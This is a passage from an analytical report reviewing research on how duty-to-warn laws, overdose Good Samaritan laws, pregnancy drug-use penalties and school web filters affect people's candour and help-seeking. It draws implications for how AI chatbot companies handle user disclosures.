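The judges disagreed about how this would affect candour. The majority accepted that patients often voice threats in therapy but carry out very few, so it told therapists not to reveal threats routinely and to break a confidence only to avert danger to others, and then discreetly. In dissent, Justice Clark predicted that some potentially violent people would avoid treatment, that others would come but hold back, and that a broken confidence would ruin the trust that treatment depends on. Clark thought the result would be "a net increase in violence". No data supported this forecast, but researchers can test it.

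### What teenagers say they would tell a doctor

Ford and colleagues (1997) report the best experiment on promises of confidentiality in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*. They randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban high schools in California to hear one of three recordings of a visit to an ordinary doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention it. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire.

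Among those who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to tell this doctor sensitive things about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises had a larger effect on willingness to come back, which was 53% with no promise, 62% with the conditional promise and 72% with the unconditional one.

An honest doctor can't promise unconditional confidentiality, so the practical choice is between explaining the exceptions and saying nothing. The share of students willing to return was nine percentage points higher when the doctor explained the exceptions than when the doctor said nothing, but each group had fewer than 200 students, so the gap could be due to chance. There is no sign that explaining the exceptions drives more people away. However, the students were reacting to a recording in a classroom, with no secret of their own at stake,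 and more than half would have kept quiet whatever the doctor promised.

Patients with something to lose react more strongly, or say they would. Reddy and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, surveyed girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. They asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents about prescribed contraceptives. Of 950 girls, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation, an advocacy group. But 99% said they would go on having sex. The rule would have deterred almost nobody from having sex, and the clinics would have lost much of their contact with the girls.

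A later national survey suggests a milder effect. The medical news site MDedge reports that most of the 1,526 girls surveyed would keep using their clinic despite notification, or would use condoms and other products sold without a prescription. About 60% said their parents already knew they went there, so notification would change little for them. Only about 1% said their sole reaction would be to stop having sex. In both surveys, researchers asked girls already at a clinic to predict their behaviour under a rule many had reason to dislike, so the true effect on attendance may be smaller than these answers suggest.

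### Homicide in states with a duty to warn

After the California ruling, most other states adopted some version of the duty, at different times and in different forms. By 2011 a majority had a mandatory duty, while others only permitted therapists to break confidentiality over a threat. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, used these differences to test whether the laws reduce killings. The study covers 1981 to 2003 and takes its main homicide figures from death certificates. In simplified form, the model is:

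ln(homicide rate) = α × (mandatory duty) + β × (discretionary duty) + controls + state effect + year effect

The mandatory duty variable is 1 in years when a state has such a law and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for permanent differences in violence between states, and the year effect accounts for national rises and falls. The controls include unemployment, police spending, other crimes and the number of psychiatrists. The coefficient α measures how much higher or lower a state's homicide rate was after it adopted a mandatory duty than the model would otherwise predict.

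Edwards estimates that the law increased killings by about 6% (α = 0.058), as Clark predicted. The estimate of α falls to 0.045 if the law is counted only from its first full year. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), puts the increase at 5%, or 0.4 killings per 100,000 people a year.

Several checks support the result. The duty usually arises only when the therapist can identify the intended victim, so any effect should be larger for killings by people the victim knew. When Edwards excluded killings by strangers, the estimate rose to 0.123, or about 13%. The laws had no consistent relationship with car theft, larceny or robbery, and homicides had not started to rise two years before a law took effect.

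Even so, I would not put much weight on the 5%. The main estimate has a standard error of 0.030, so plausible values run from about zero to 12%. An early draft, whose abstract Behar (2010) reposted in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, gave nearly double the later figure. California contributes nothing to the before-and-after comparison, because its duty predates 1981. Sixteen states adopted a mandatory duty between 1985 and 1991, while crack cocaine was spreading unevenly across American cities. Edwards tries to control for crack with drug deaths and cocaine arrests, but acknowledges that good measures are scarce.

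In four states, courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty if the right case came up. After those rulings, killings by people the victim knew fell there by about 16% relative to the model's prediction. The theory doesn't easily explain why a firm duty would cause killings but a probable one would prevent them, so some of these changes may have little to do with therapy.

The size of the effect is also a problem. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were the same, a 5% rise in all homicides would require killings by this group to rise by half. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it includes people the laws kept out of treatment. That makes the effect more plausible, but it is still large for a rule that many therapists misunderstand. When Pabian and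 colleagues surveyed psychologists, 76% chose the wrong description of their own state's law.

Even if the laws raise homicide rates, we don't know how. Patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, or therapists may turn dangerous patients away for fear of a lawsuit. Edwards does not try to separate these explanations. In surveys that Edwards cites, between a quarter and 60% of therapists thought patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence or other sensitive matters, but therapists had an interest in criticising a rule that exposed them to lawsuits. Their fear of liability may be exaggerated. Soulier and colleagues, in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, examined 70 appeals in such cases and found that the people suing won only six.

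The difference between these explanations matters for AI companies. Patients may say less because they could be reported, or therapists may avoid dangerous patients because they could be held liable. In the second case, patients may be as candid as ever with anyone willing to see them. An AI company facing lawsuits over missed threats has a similar reason to close the accounts of users who seem dangerous.

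Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, also found that teenage suicides rose by about 9% in states with these laws, while adult suicides did not change. The laws concern threats to others, but frightened teenagers may not know where the exception to confidentiality ends and may avoid mentioning suicide as well. However, adults misunderstand the rules too, so it isn't obvious why only teenagers would react.

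### Suicidal people and the fear of hospital

The most direct evidence about hiding comes from suicidal patients, whom a therapist may be able to have hospitalised against their will. Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, asked 107 therapy clients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Nearly three-quarters feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought was likely if they told. Shame mattered too, but less. Of the 64 who answered further questions, nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

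We can't tell how many of these people were in serious danger, and some may have had passing thoughts that no therapist would have acted on. In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues studied patients who were clearly in danger, because they attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a standard questionnaire. Of 42 eligible patients, 26 agreed to an interview, and their reasons for not reporting suicidal thoughts included fear of what would follow disclosure, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). The interviews can't show how common this fear is, but they show that it keeps some of the people the questionnaire is meant to identify from reporting their suicidal thoughts.

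Some young people don't tell mental health professionals about their suicidal thoughts because they doubt that what they say will stay confidential. *Non-disclosing youth* found that 25.9% of participants gave this reason, compared with 15.8% who said the thoughts interfered with their lives less than their other problems did.

Many people disclose only part of what they are thinking. One participant in *I just held it to myself* (2026), a set of interviews about suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her plan or how close she was to acting. Another played down thoughts of self-harm because she expected to be committed before anyone tried therapy or medication. This is a disguise, much like a chatbot user's cover story. The patient keeps getting help, but the therapist sees a milder problem than the real one.

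The fear can also spread to people who have never been hospitalised. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (2026) analysed TikTok videos and classed about a third of them under "disclosure as punitive", including accounts of hospitalisation after an honest answer. The videos may well make this seem more common than it is, since people have less reason to post about an uneventful conversation with a therapist.

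People may be more candid with software than with a person. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of these denials may have been true. Others probably reflect embarrassment about discussing the thoughts aloud, or concern about what the interviewer might do.

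If people confide in an app partly because it can't send anyone to their door, a chatbot could lose that advantage once users expect its maker to read and report what they write. *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (2026), which gathered young adults' views to inform the design of automated tools for suicide crisis planning, gives some reason to think so. Participants feared that professionals would report or hospitalise them, and some held back because they did not know the rules. One student, studying away from home, was not fully honest with a university counsellor because they were unsure of the local reporting laws. These fears concern human professionals, but a chatbot user knows even less about who might read a message and what that reader would do.

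### Why therapists should sometimes report anyway

Even so, a therapist shouldn't stay silent when a patient names a victim. Tarasoff had not agreed to bear the risk of Poddar's treatment, and she couldn't protect herself from a danger she didn't know about. If warned, her family might not have let him move in with her brother. The majority thought the lives that warnings might save justified some unnecessary ones. It gave the example of a patient who plans to assassinate the president, a case where few people would want the therapist to stay silent just because predictions of violence are often wrong.

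A duty to report can save lives even if it makes some patients less candid. Suppose that 100 patients would tell a therapist about a serious plan to attack someone if therapy were confidential, and that therapy alone would prevent 40 of the attacks. If therapists also warned victims and called the police, and all 100 patients still disclosed their plans, they would prevent 60. Now suppose the duty makes some patients hide their plans, and therapy prevents none of those patients' attacks. The duty still prevents more attacks than confidential therapy as long as at least 67 patients disclose their plans. If only 50 do, it prevents 30, which is 10 fewer than confidential therapy would.

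Whether reporting reduces harm overall depends on how candid patients are, how well therapy works on its own and how much a report adds. Nobody knows the real figures. A report may add nothing if it leads to a short police interview and the patient then quits therapy. The argument for reporting is strongest when the danger is imminent and somebody can act on the warning, because therapy then has little time to work.

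### Ways to keep patients talking

A narrow exception to confidentiality leaves patients free to say more. Arizona's law applies only when a patient explicitly threatens an identifiable victim with imminent serious harm and seems to have the intent and ability to carry out the threat. Under that rule, patients can talk about rage, revenge fantasies or a wish to die without triggering the duty to warn. In the Tarasoff case, Justice Mosk wanted to limit the duty to therapists who had predicted violence. A therapist who can lose a lawsuit for failing to predict an attack has a reason to report doubtful cases. Edwards's results don't show whether softer rules are safer, because the estimated effect of discretionary laws is close to zero and the margin of error runs from a tenth fewer homicides to a tenth more.

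Many of Blanchard's participants wanted to know in advance what would put them in hospital. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), therapists of military clients describe telling clients that suicidal thoughts alone needn't mean hospital, and that if hospital became a serious possibility, therapist and client would discuss it first. Therapists who talked to a patient before reporting a threat have also said that this left the relationship unharmed or improved it, while reporting without warning damaged it.

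Patients can also use advance notice to decide what to leave out. Someone who knows that disclosing a plan and a date will lead to hospital can admit to suicidal thoughts and deny the plan. But patients already do this because of rumours, and many seem to think the rule is harsher than it is. An accurate explanation should make honesty less frightening for them, though it will do little for a patient who has a plan and already understands the rule.

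The person who makes a report probably helps most by staying involved afterwards. The law only weakly encourages therapists to do this. As *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out, a warning alone satisfies the legal duty, so a therapist can make a telephone call and then end the treatment. A law that required AI companies only to notify the police would have the same weakness.

An AI company is in a worse position than a therapist to report what people tell it. The California court based its duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and it held that the campus police owed Tarasoff no warning because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar. A chatbot company could argue that it is more like the police. Whatever the courts decide, a therapist knows the patient's name and history, can ask whether a threat was serious, and can arrange to see the patient again next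 week. The reviewer at an AI company is a stranger reading a transcript, and the user never agreed to talk to them. The user can also leave and start again elsewhere in a minute, without having to find a new therapist or explain everything from the beginning. If the reviewer misunderstands a joke or a violent story, the user may have no chance to explain it until the police question them.

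## Drug users' willingness to seek help when it may bring arrest

Most of the evidence about therapy comes from patients describing what they hid or would hide. Research on illegal drugs can also compare recorded outcomes, because American states have changed their penalties at different times and officials record nearly every birth and death. Almost every state has reduced penalties by promising not to punish some people who call for help at an overdose, while about half have increased them by treating drug use during pregnancy as a form of child abuse or neglect.

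Shielding callers is a form of harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from a risky act without first requiring the person to stop. Other examples are providing clean needles to people who inject drugs and supplying naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Harm reduction depends on people admitting what they do. Paramedics lose less time if somebody tells them that a patient took fentanyl, and a doctor can offer methadone, a safer substitute for heroin, only to a patient who admits to using heroin.

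### Calling an ambulance to an overdose

Other drug users are often the only witnesses to an overdose, and most of them don't call 911, the US emergency number, according to *Overdose responses among rural people who use drugs*. Common reasons are fear of the police and a belief that the victim doesn't need an ambulance. Witnesses also fear losing public housing or benefits, according to *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance*, a survey in Indiana. Having naloxone in the house doesn't remove the need for help, because a person revived with it can overdose again up to 90 minutes later, according to *It's a last straw situation* (2026), a study of rural Ohio.

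New Mexico passed the first Good Samaritan law for overdoses in 2007. By 2020, 47 states and Washington, DC, had one, according to *Drug Misuse* (2021), a comparison of the laws by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). These laws protect the person who calls for help against punishment for certain drug offences that the police discover because of the call. Many also protect the person who overdosed.

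The laws give callers only limited protection. In 44 of the 48 laws, immunity covers possessing drugs but not selling them. Alabama's law covers only minor offences, such as possessing marijuana for personal use, so it offers little protection to someone holding heroin. In six states, police can still arrest a caller and prosecutors can still bring a charge, though the caller can get it dismissed before trial. Only 25 of the laws stop a court from using the offence to revoke the caller's probation or parole.

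Some laws add conditions that would be hard to remember in an emergency. Minnesota protects only the first person to call, who must also give a name, stay until help arrives and cooperate with the authorities. In Georgia, immunity can depend on whether the drugs weigh less than four grams. Ohio lets a person use the immunity at most twice and may require them to get a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days. It gives no protection to people on parole or probation, although they risk more by calling than most people do.

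### Who knows about the law and believes it

GAO found seven studies of whether people likely to witness an overdose knew about their state's law. The share who did ranged from 15% to 77%, partly because the studies sampled different groups. One study of police officers found that fewer than a quarter had heard of the law more than a year after it passed. In another, covering 20 states, 91% of officers had heard of it, but many could not accurately describe whom it protected or from what.

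In two studies from the same review, people who knew about the law were more likely to call for help. This doesn't prove that knowing the law caused them to call. People already willing to call may pay more attention to the rules, and courses that explain the law usually also teach people how to respond to an overdose.

Drug users who know the law may still not call for help. *Good Samaritan laws and overdose mortality in the United States* (Hamilton, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews from Colorado, where the law at the time protected callers from prosecution but not arrest. Even people trained in overdose response said they would rarely call. They expected the police to arrest them for something else, such as an outstanding warrant, and found local officers aggressive.

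To illustrate how these problems combine with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 witnesses would call an ambulance if they did not fear arrest. Half of them have heard of the law, 40% of those believe it, and it covers half of the believers. The law then produces 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100 extra calls. Either telling everyone about the law or extending its protection to everyone would raise that to 200, and doing both would raise it to 400. But if the police arrested a caller and the story spread, belief might fall by half, which would halve the number of extra calls.

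The calculation assumes that people the law doesn't protect know this and don't call for help. But some will call because they wrongly think it protects them. The call may save a life, but if it ends in an arrest, the caller's friends are less likely to call next time.

### Whether the laws reduce deaths

McClellan, Lambdin and colleagues (2018), in *Opioid-overdose laws association with opioid use and overdose mortality*, used national death records from 2000 to 2014 to compare states with and without Good Samaritan laws. Opioid deaths were 15% lower where such a law was in force. The result is at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050), so chance could plausibly explain it.

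GAO reviewed this study and three others. Two of the others estimated reductions of 11% to 14% that were not statistically significant. The third, which covered five Midwestern states, estimated reductions of 1% to 16%, only some of them significant. All four found effects in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they are not independent evidence because they used the same federal death records. GAO also cites a comparison of New York with New Jersey, which had no such law at the time. After New York passed its law, more people there went to hospital with accidental opioid overdoses, as expected if more witnesses were calling for help.

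Hamilton and colleagues studied the years 2013 to 2018, when fentanyl was spreading, and separated the laws by strength. They used deaths in more than 3,000 counties and adjusted for age, race, income, other drug laws and the tendency of neighbouring counties to have similar death rates. Many states had passed a Good Samaritan law and a law widening access to naloxone at about the same time, so the study mostly estimates their combined effect.

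When a Good Samaritan law protected callers from arrest, overdose deaths did not fall in the year it took effect. They were 3% lower than expected a year later and 7% lower after two years (plausible range 3% to 11%). Laws that protected callers only at a later stage, such as prosecution, made no detectable difference. This pattern fits the fears of the people in Colorado, since a night in jail is a serious harm even if the charge is later dropped. The delay makes sense if people need time to hear about the law and see whether the police follow it.

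Another of the study's results is harder to believe. Good Samaritan laws without a naloxone law appeared to cut overdose deaths by 16%, more than twice the effect of having both. That estimate comes from six states, most of which had only a Good Samaritan law for less than a year, and Hamilton and colleagues advise caution. The result suggests that the model may not fully separate the effects of the laws from those of other changes at the time.

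*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018*, however, found that overdose deaths rose after states passed Good Samaritan laws, which were meant to reduce them. The increase was about 404 deaths per 300 million people, which is small next to the more than 70,000 Americans who died of overdoses in 2019. States may have passed these laws because deaths were already climbing, or just as fentanyl reached them. In either case, deaths would have risen even if the laws did no harm.

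Death rates also change a lot for other reasons. March's *Good Samaritan Laws and Illicit Drug Crime* (2026) reports that opioid deaths fell by nearly 24% between 2023 and 2024, long after most states had passed their laws. Changes that large make a real effect of 7% hard to detect. Protection from arrest probably saves some lives, but the evidence that weaker promises do so is poor.

### Punishing drug use in pregnancy

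Some states instead penalise women who use drugs while pregnant. Depending on the state, they may prosecute the woman, confine her for treatment or count the drug use as child abuse or neglect, which can lead to her losing custody of the baby. Faherty, Kranz and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Punitive and Reporting State Policies Related to Substance Use*, tested whether these policies reduce the number of babies born with withdrawal symptoms, mostly from opioids. Using data on nearly 4.6 million births in eight states between 2003 and 2014, they compared the change in states that adopted a policy with the change over the same years in states that did not.

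In states without a punitive policy, 46 in every 10,000 babies had drug withdrawal, after adjustment for differences between families and counties. The rate was 57 in the first full year after a state adopted such a policy and 60 in later years. If the policies deterred drug use, they did not deter enough to lower this rate.

Newborn withdrawal is an imperfect measure, though, because methadone can also cause it, and a woman taking methadone under a doctor's care is much safer than one using heroin. A policy that pushed women into treatment might therefore raise the number of withdrawal cases while making babies better off. This is unlikely, because Danielle Atkins and Christine Durrance found that fewer pregnant women entered drug treatment in states with punitive policies (cited in Boone and McMichael, 2021, *State-Created Fetal Harm*). The wider evidence on withdrawal is split. *Laws punishing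 drug use during pregnancy likely worsen health outcomes*, from Columbia University's public health school, describes a research review in which two studies found little change and two found an increase.

Faherty and colleagues also looked at rules that only require health workers to report suspected drug use, and found no clear link with withdrawal. But they could not rule out harm, because the plausible range for the first year ran from 18% lower odds of withdrawal to 60% higher.

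### Tennessee's fetal assault law

From April 2014 to June 2016, Tennessee prosecutors could charge a woman with assault for harming her baby by using illegal narcotics during pregnancy. Boone and McMichael used the law's clear beginning and end to study its effects, with data on every recorded birth, stillbirth after 20 weeks and infant death in the United States from 2005 to 2017.

The share of women giving birth in Tennessee who had received some prenatal care fell from about 94% before the law to a low of about 83% afterwards. Compared with the trend in other states, the law reduced the share by 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 5,400 mothers in 2015. Stillbirths rose by 0.225 per 1,000 births and deaths in the first four weeks of life by 0.711, or about 20 more stillbirths and 60 more infant deaths given Tennessee's 87,432 births that year. Boone and McMichael got similar results when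 they compared Tennessee only with its neighbours, or with a weighted mixture of states that had matched its earlier trends.

These numbers are alarming, but they come from one state, so anything else that changed there at the same time could distort them. The fall in prenatal care is also surprisingly large. In Faherty and colleagues' data, about 87 babies in every 10,000 in neighbouring Kentucky had withdrawal. At that rate, Tennessee would have had about 760 such babies in 2015, a seventh of the number of mothers the law supposedly kept from care. The law could have deterred other women too, since many more women use drugs than have a baby in withdrawal, and some who used none may have feared a false accusation. But part of the drop may have had another cause, such as a change in how hospitals filled in birth certificates.

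The gap also grew to 10.2 points after the law expired. Boone and McMichael suggest that the law did lasting damage to women's trust in doctors. This is possible, since news of a law's end spreads more slowly than news of an arrest. But a separate problem with Tennessee's records would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the figures which was the cause.

Newer studies find smaller effects. Bruzelius and colleagues (2025) examined more than 124 million births between 1989 and 2019. They compared births in Tennessee, Alabama and South Carolina while those states criminalised drug use in pregnancy with births in other places and years. Allen (2026), in *The Effect of Criminalizing Illicit Drug Use in Pregnancy*, reports that the share of mothers who received any prenatal care was 4.4 percentage points lower under these laws. The share of births in hospitals and other medical facilities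 fell by 1.8 points, though the true drop could plausibly be close to zero. The laws were not strongly linked to how early women began care or how many of the recommended visits they made. Allen notes that the data don't show which women used drugs or knew about the law.

*County-Level Pregnancy Criminalization Rates and Prenatal Care Initiation and Utilization in Alabama* (Riley, Jahn and Wallace, 2026) examines local arrests instead of state laws, using data on 474,232 births and 447 pregnancy-related arrests. Women in the counties with the highest arrest rates were 11% more likely than women in counties with no recorded arrests to start prenatal care in the last third of pregnancy or not at all. Only 8% of women overall started that late or never started, so the difference is less than one percentage point.

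Riley and colleagues had expected a stronger effect among racial minorities. They found one among Latina women but not among Black women, who were slightly less likely to receive inadequate care in the high-arrest counties. This makes a simple explanation based on fear harder to defend. But all these women lived under the same state law. If a famous case frightened women across Alabama, comparing its counties would miss most of the effect.

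### Staying away from the doctor and keeping quiet there

Avoiding care and concealing drug use during care are different reactions. Birth certificates record whether a woman saw a doctor but not what she told the doctor, so the evidence on concealment comes mostly from interviews.

*A Rapid Review of Perinatal Healthcare Experiences of Women* describes research in which most women who used drugs feared that if they went to prenatal care, they would be reported and lose their children. A few went anyway, because they put the baby's health first and thought that attending would improve their chances of keeping the child. Other women hid the pregnancy by isolating themselves and avoiding doctors. Some of those who attended were too anxious about child protection services to disclose their full history.

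Pregnant women who skip appointments to hide drug use also miss care that has nothing to do with drugs. In Kern County, California, women commonly did this to avoid tests that could reveal drug use, according to *Gaps in the congenital syphilis prevention cascade*. They also missed the chance to find and treat syphilis, which can pass to the baby. A woman who attends but doesn't mention drugs still gets the syphilis test, but her doctor may not know to offer methadone or to watch the newborn for withdrawal.

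*Maternal Substance Use* points out that punitive laws can make doctors unwilling to find out about drug use, as well as making patients unwilling to disclose it. If neither raises the subject, the patient's record looks like that of a woman who uses no drugs, and official figures may show a fall in drug use even if drug use has not fallen.

### Whether leniency encourages drug use

Critics of Good Samaritan laws worry that people will take more drugs if an overdose is less likely to end in arrest. In this report's opening calculation, a lower penalty does draw back some of the people who had given up. McClellan and colleagues looked for this effect in a national survey covering 2002 to 2014 and found no significant link between the laws and non-medical opioid use. The survey relies on people admitting to drug use, so it isn't conclusive. But the laws offer immunity only when someone may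 be dying, so they seem unlikely to persuade people to start taking heroin.

Drug-sale offences fell significantly in four of five categories after states passed the laws, according to North Dakota State University's *Good Samaritan Laws May Save Lives and Reduce Drug Crime*. It attributes the fall to more emergency calls, which bring more police to places where people sell drugs. This is some evidence against the related fear that dealers will operate more freely, but police records are a doubtful guide because recorded offences also fall when officers make fewer arrests.

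The argument for penalties is stronger in pregnancy, because the drug use may harm someone else. When Tennessee legislators tried to revive the fetal assault law in 2019, a sponsor said its intent was "to protect babies, period." Supporters also presented prosecution as a way to get women into treatment, and some mothers see child protection services as a route to recovery. Fear of penalties may also lead some women to stop using drugs before their first appointment, though this delays their medical care.

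Treatment was scarce in Tennessee, however. A woman could escape the charge by completing a treatment programme, but the law created no new places. *Pregnant women and substance use* reports that journalists called every listed programme that claimed to treat pregnant women and found only five that accepted both pregnant women and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Two of those were full, and the other three had fewer than 50 beds between them. The law could therefore threaten many more women than it could help, so its results are little evidence of how a penalty would work if it came with a guaranteed place in treatment.

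### From drug users to chatbot users

Good Samaritan laws leave drug possession illegal and limit the penalties only when somebody asks for help. An AI company could similarly refuse to explain how to make fentanyl but promise not to ban anyone for telling the chatbot that a friend has overdosed on it. The promise would have to be short enough for a frightened person to remember. The company would also have to keep it in both automated and human review, because a user banned for describing an overdose would warn others, just as a caller would after being arrested.

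A company can make this promise about its own penalties, but not about what the police will do if they obtain the conversation. Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters, since protection that began only after an arrest had no measurable effect. A company that wants users to be candid about drugs therefore has to be clear about both when it will close an account and when it will contact the police.

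Changing chatbots is much easier than changing hospitals, so a penalty may drive away a larger share of chatbot users than of pregnant women. However, a chatbot user who leaves loses less than a pregnant woman who does, if the next service is willing to help.

The biggest difference is who could be hurt. A drug user mainly risks his or her own life, and calling an ambulance doesn't make anyone more dangerous. But a chatbot that helps someone plan a poisoning increases the danger to another person. Most Good Samaritan laws make a similar distinction by not protecting people who sell drugs.

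Pregnancy falls between these cases. Drug use can harm the baby, yet the threat of prosecution seems to have kept some women from care that would have protected both mother and baby. Leniency makes sense there because most of these women want a healthy baby, as their doctors do. A poisoner shares no such interest with a potential victim, and a promise of immunity would give the poisoner no reason to be honest. The same promise could still help a user in despair who asks how much of a medicine would kill an adult, if the user says why.

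## School web filters and student monitoring

Schools restrict what children do online more tightly than most companies restrict adults, and researchers have surveyed pupils about these restrictions for years. The consequences are usually mild, such as a blocked page or a teacher asking about a search, though a few cases involve the police.

Most American schools use both web filters and monitoring software. A filter blocks sites and apps considered unsuitable, much like a chatbot's refusal. Monitoring software lets pupils write and search but tracks what they do, including their emails, their searches and what is on their screens. When it detects something worrying, it alerts school staff or sometimes the police, and the pupil may then face a penalty.

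Pupils who dislike these tools can circumvent them by reaching a blocked site another way. They can also censor themselves by not writing or searching for something, or disguise themselves or their purpose by giving false information, such as a false age. Surveys of pupils have measured a lot of circumvention and some self-censorship, but very little disguise.

### How many pupils get round school filters

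The Children's Internet Protection Act requires American school districts that accept federal discounts on internet equipment to keep children from seeing graphic and obscene images online. But many districts block far more than the law requires, sometimes for political reasons, according to The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025).

*Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports a 2024 national survey of 1,316 high school students and 1,006 teachers by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. Of the teachers, 97% said their school used a web filter, and 75% said students at their school had used a workaround. Of the students, 62% said they had used one.

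Circumvention is therefore normal in these schools. The survey doesn't show how often students do it or what they want to reach, but many have an innocent reason to do it. About 70% of both students and teachers said the filter had blocked something students needed for an assignment, and 46% of students said this had happened at least three times in the past school year. Many also said filters were more likely to block material about sexual orientation or reproductive health. About four in five students agreed that schools should block explicit content, so most don't object to filtering itself.

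A teacher who catches a student using a workaround learns little about what the student was doing, since the student might be looking for pornography or finishing an essay. A workaround stops being a useful warning sign once many people use it for harmless purposes, and the same is true of chatbot users' false claims about their profession.

One common method is a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere. This can hide which sites the user visits and make the user appear to be in another country. In a British survey from May 2026, 27% of children who had used a VPN did so to reach particular sites, apps or games, according to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). Of these, 40%, or about one in nine of all the children who had used a VPN, said their school or home network had blocked what they wanted.

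### Teaching pupils to handle risk

Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, surveyed 35 schools between April and July 2009 and compared two approaches to filtering. Thirteen schools had "locked down" systems, where pupils could open almost no site until staff or the local authority approved it. Others had "managed" systems, which blocked fewer sites and relied more on pupils' judgement.

According to Ofsted's *The safe use of new technologies* (2010), pupils in schools with managed systems knew more about staying safe than pupils in schools with locked-down systems. Locked-down systems protected pupils at school but left them more vulnerable overall, because the pupils got little practice at judging risk. The inspectors compared these pupils to children who always hold a parent's hand to cross the road and never learn to cross alone.

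The five schools with outstanding provision all had managed systems. This could be chance, since even if the ratings had nothing to do with the type of system, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the five would be among the 13 locked-down schools. The outstanding schools also trained all their staff, worked closely with families and taught online safety across the curriculum, any of which could explain why their pupils knew more. Ofsted judged pupils' knowledge but did not measure whether they got round the filters, so the survey can't show that stricter filters cause more circumvention.

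The inspectors did describe a simple way to encourage candour. In three primary schools, pupils who came across an unsuitable site could cover the screen with a cartoon character and then tell an adult. This makes it easy for pupils to report a problem before anyone asks how they got to the page. An AI company could offer something similar, such as a button for users who feel that a conversation has become frightening.

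### Whether home filters keep sexual material away

Filters may not reduce what children see if many children can get around them or find the same material elsewhere. Przybylski and Nash tested this in two studies of families, reported in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018). They asked parents whether they used filters and separately asked children whether they had seen images or video of nudity or sex.

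The larger study used 2010 interviews with 13,176 pairs of parents and children, mostly in the European Union. Of the children without filters, 23% had seen such material in the past year, compared with 16% of those with filters. At that rate, 15 families would have to install a filter to protect one extra child. Przybylski and Nash had decided to count the effect as useful only if that number was below 10.

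Even this small benefit is probably overstated, because the comparison did not adjust for age. About 29% of parents of 11-year-olds used filters, compared with 15% of parents of 16-year-olds, and 16-year-olds see far more sexual material with or without filters. If the study had equal numbers of children at each age, the age difference alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points, nearly half of the seven-point gap observed.

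The second study covered 1,004 British children aged 14 and 15 and their parents. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, and they found no benefit from filters. About 39% of the children had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their parents used a filter. Children in homes with filters were about twice as likely to have seen violent pornography (14% against 7%). Filters are unlikely to have caused this difference. Some parents may install one after discovering what their child watches.

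Neither study measured whether children bypassed their filters. A child with a filter at home may have seen the material on a friend's phone, on an unfiltered device or on a site the filter missed. Filters also aren't meant to block some of the material, such as health information.

Supporters of filters can reply that a filter only needs to stop casual or accidental access. The Woodhull Foundation, an advocacy group, reports in *Minors are Not Accessing Porn at Unprecedented Levels* (2024) that children come across pornography by accident more often than they look for it, and that well-used filters can reduce such accidents. BMG Research similarly found that, among children who had recently seen sexual content, 40% were scrolling when they saw it and 25% were searching for it. Most of those who saw violent content were also scrolling.

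This is a reasonable standard for a filter, and a filter can meet it even if plenty of determined teenagers get around it. But if filters prevented much accidental exposure, total exposure in the British families should have been lower, unless the accidents mostly happened to children who also looked for such material on purpose. Younger children might benefit more, but the British study did not include them.

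### VPNs after the UK's age checks

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has imposed a similar barrier nationwide. It requires services that allow pornography or certain other harmful content to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from it. A user might upload a government ID or let software estimate their age from their face. VPN use jumped after the checks began, and many people concluded that children were evading them.

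Total VPN use did rise and has stayed high. About 2.2 million people a day now use VPN apps in the UK, up from 1.2 million before the age checks, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom had earlier reported a brief spike followed by a fall to 900,000, but it has replaced that estimate with data from another supplier. The new data can't show how many of the extra users are children.

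Surveys of children have given conflicting results on whether their VPN use rose. The charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in October and November 2025 (Freeman-Tayler, 2025, *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use*). Only 8% had used a VPN in the past year, with no statistically significant change over two years. But a survey of that size could easily miss a rise of two percentage points, which would mean a quarter more children using VPNs.

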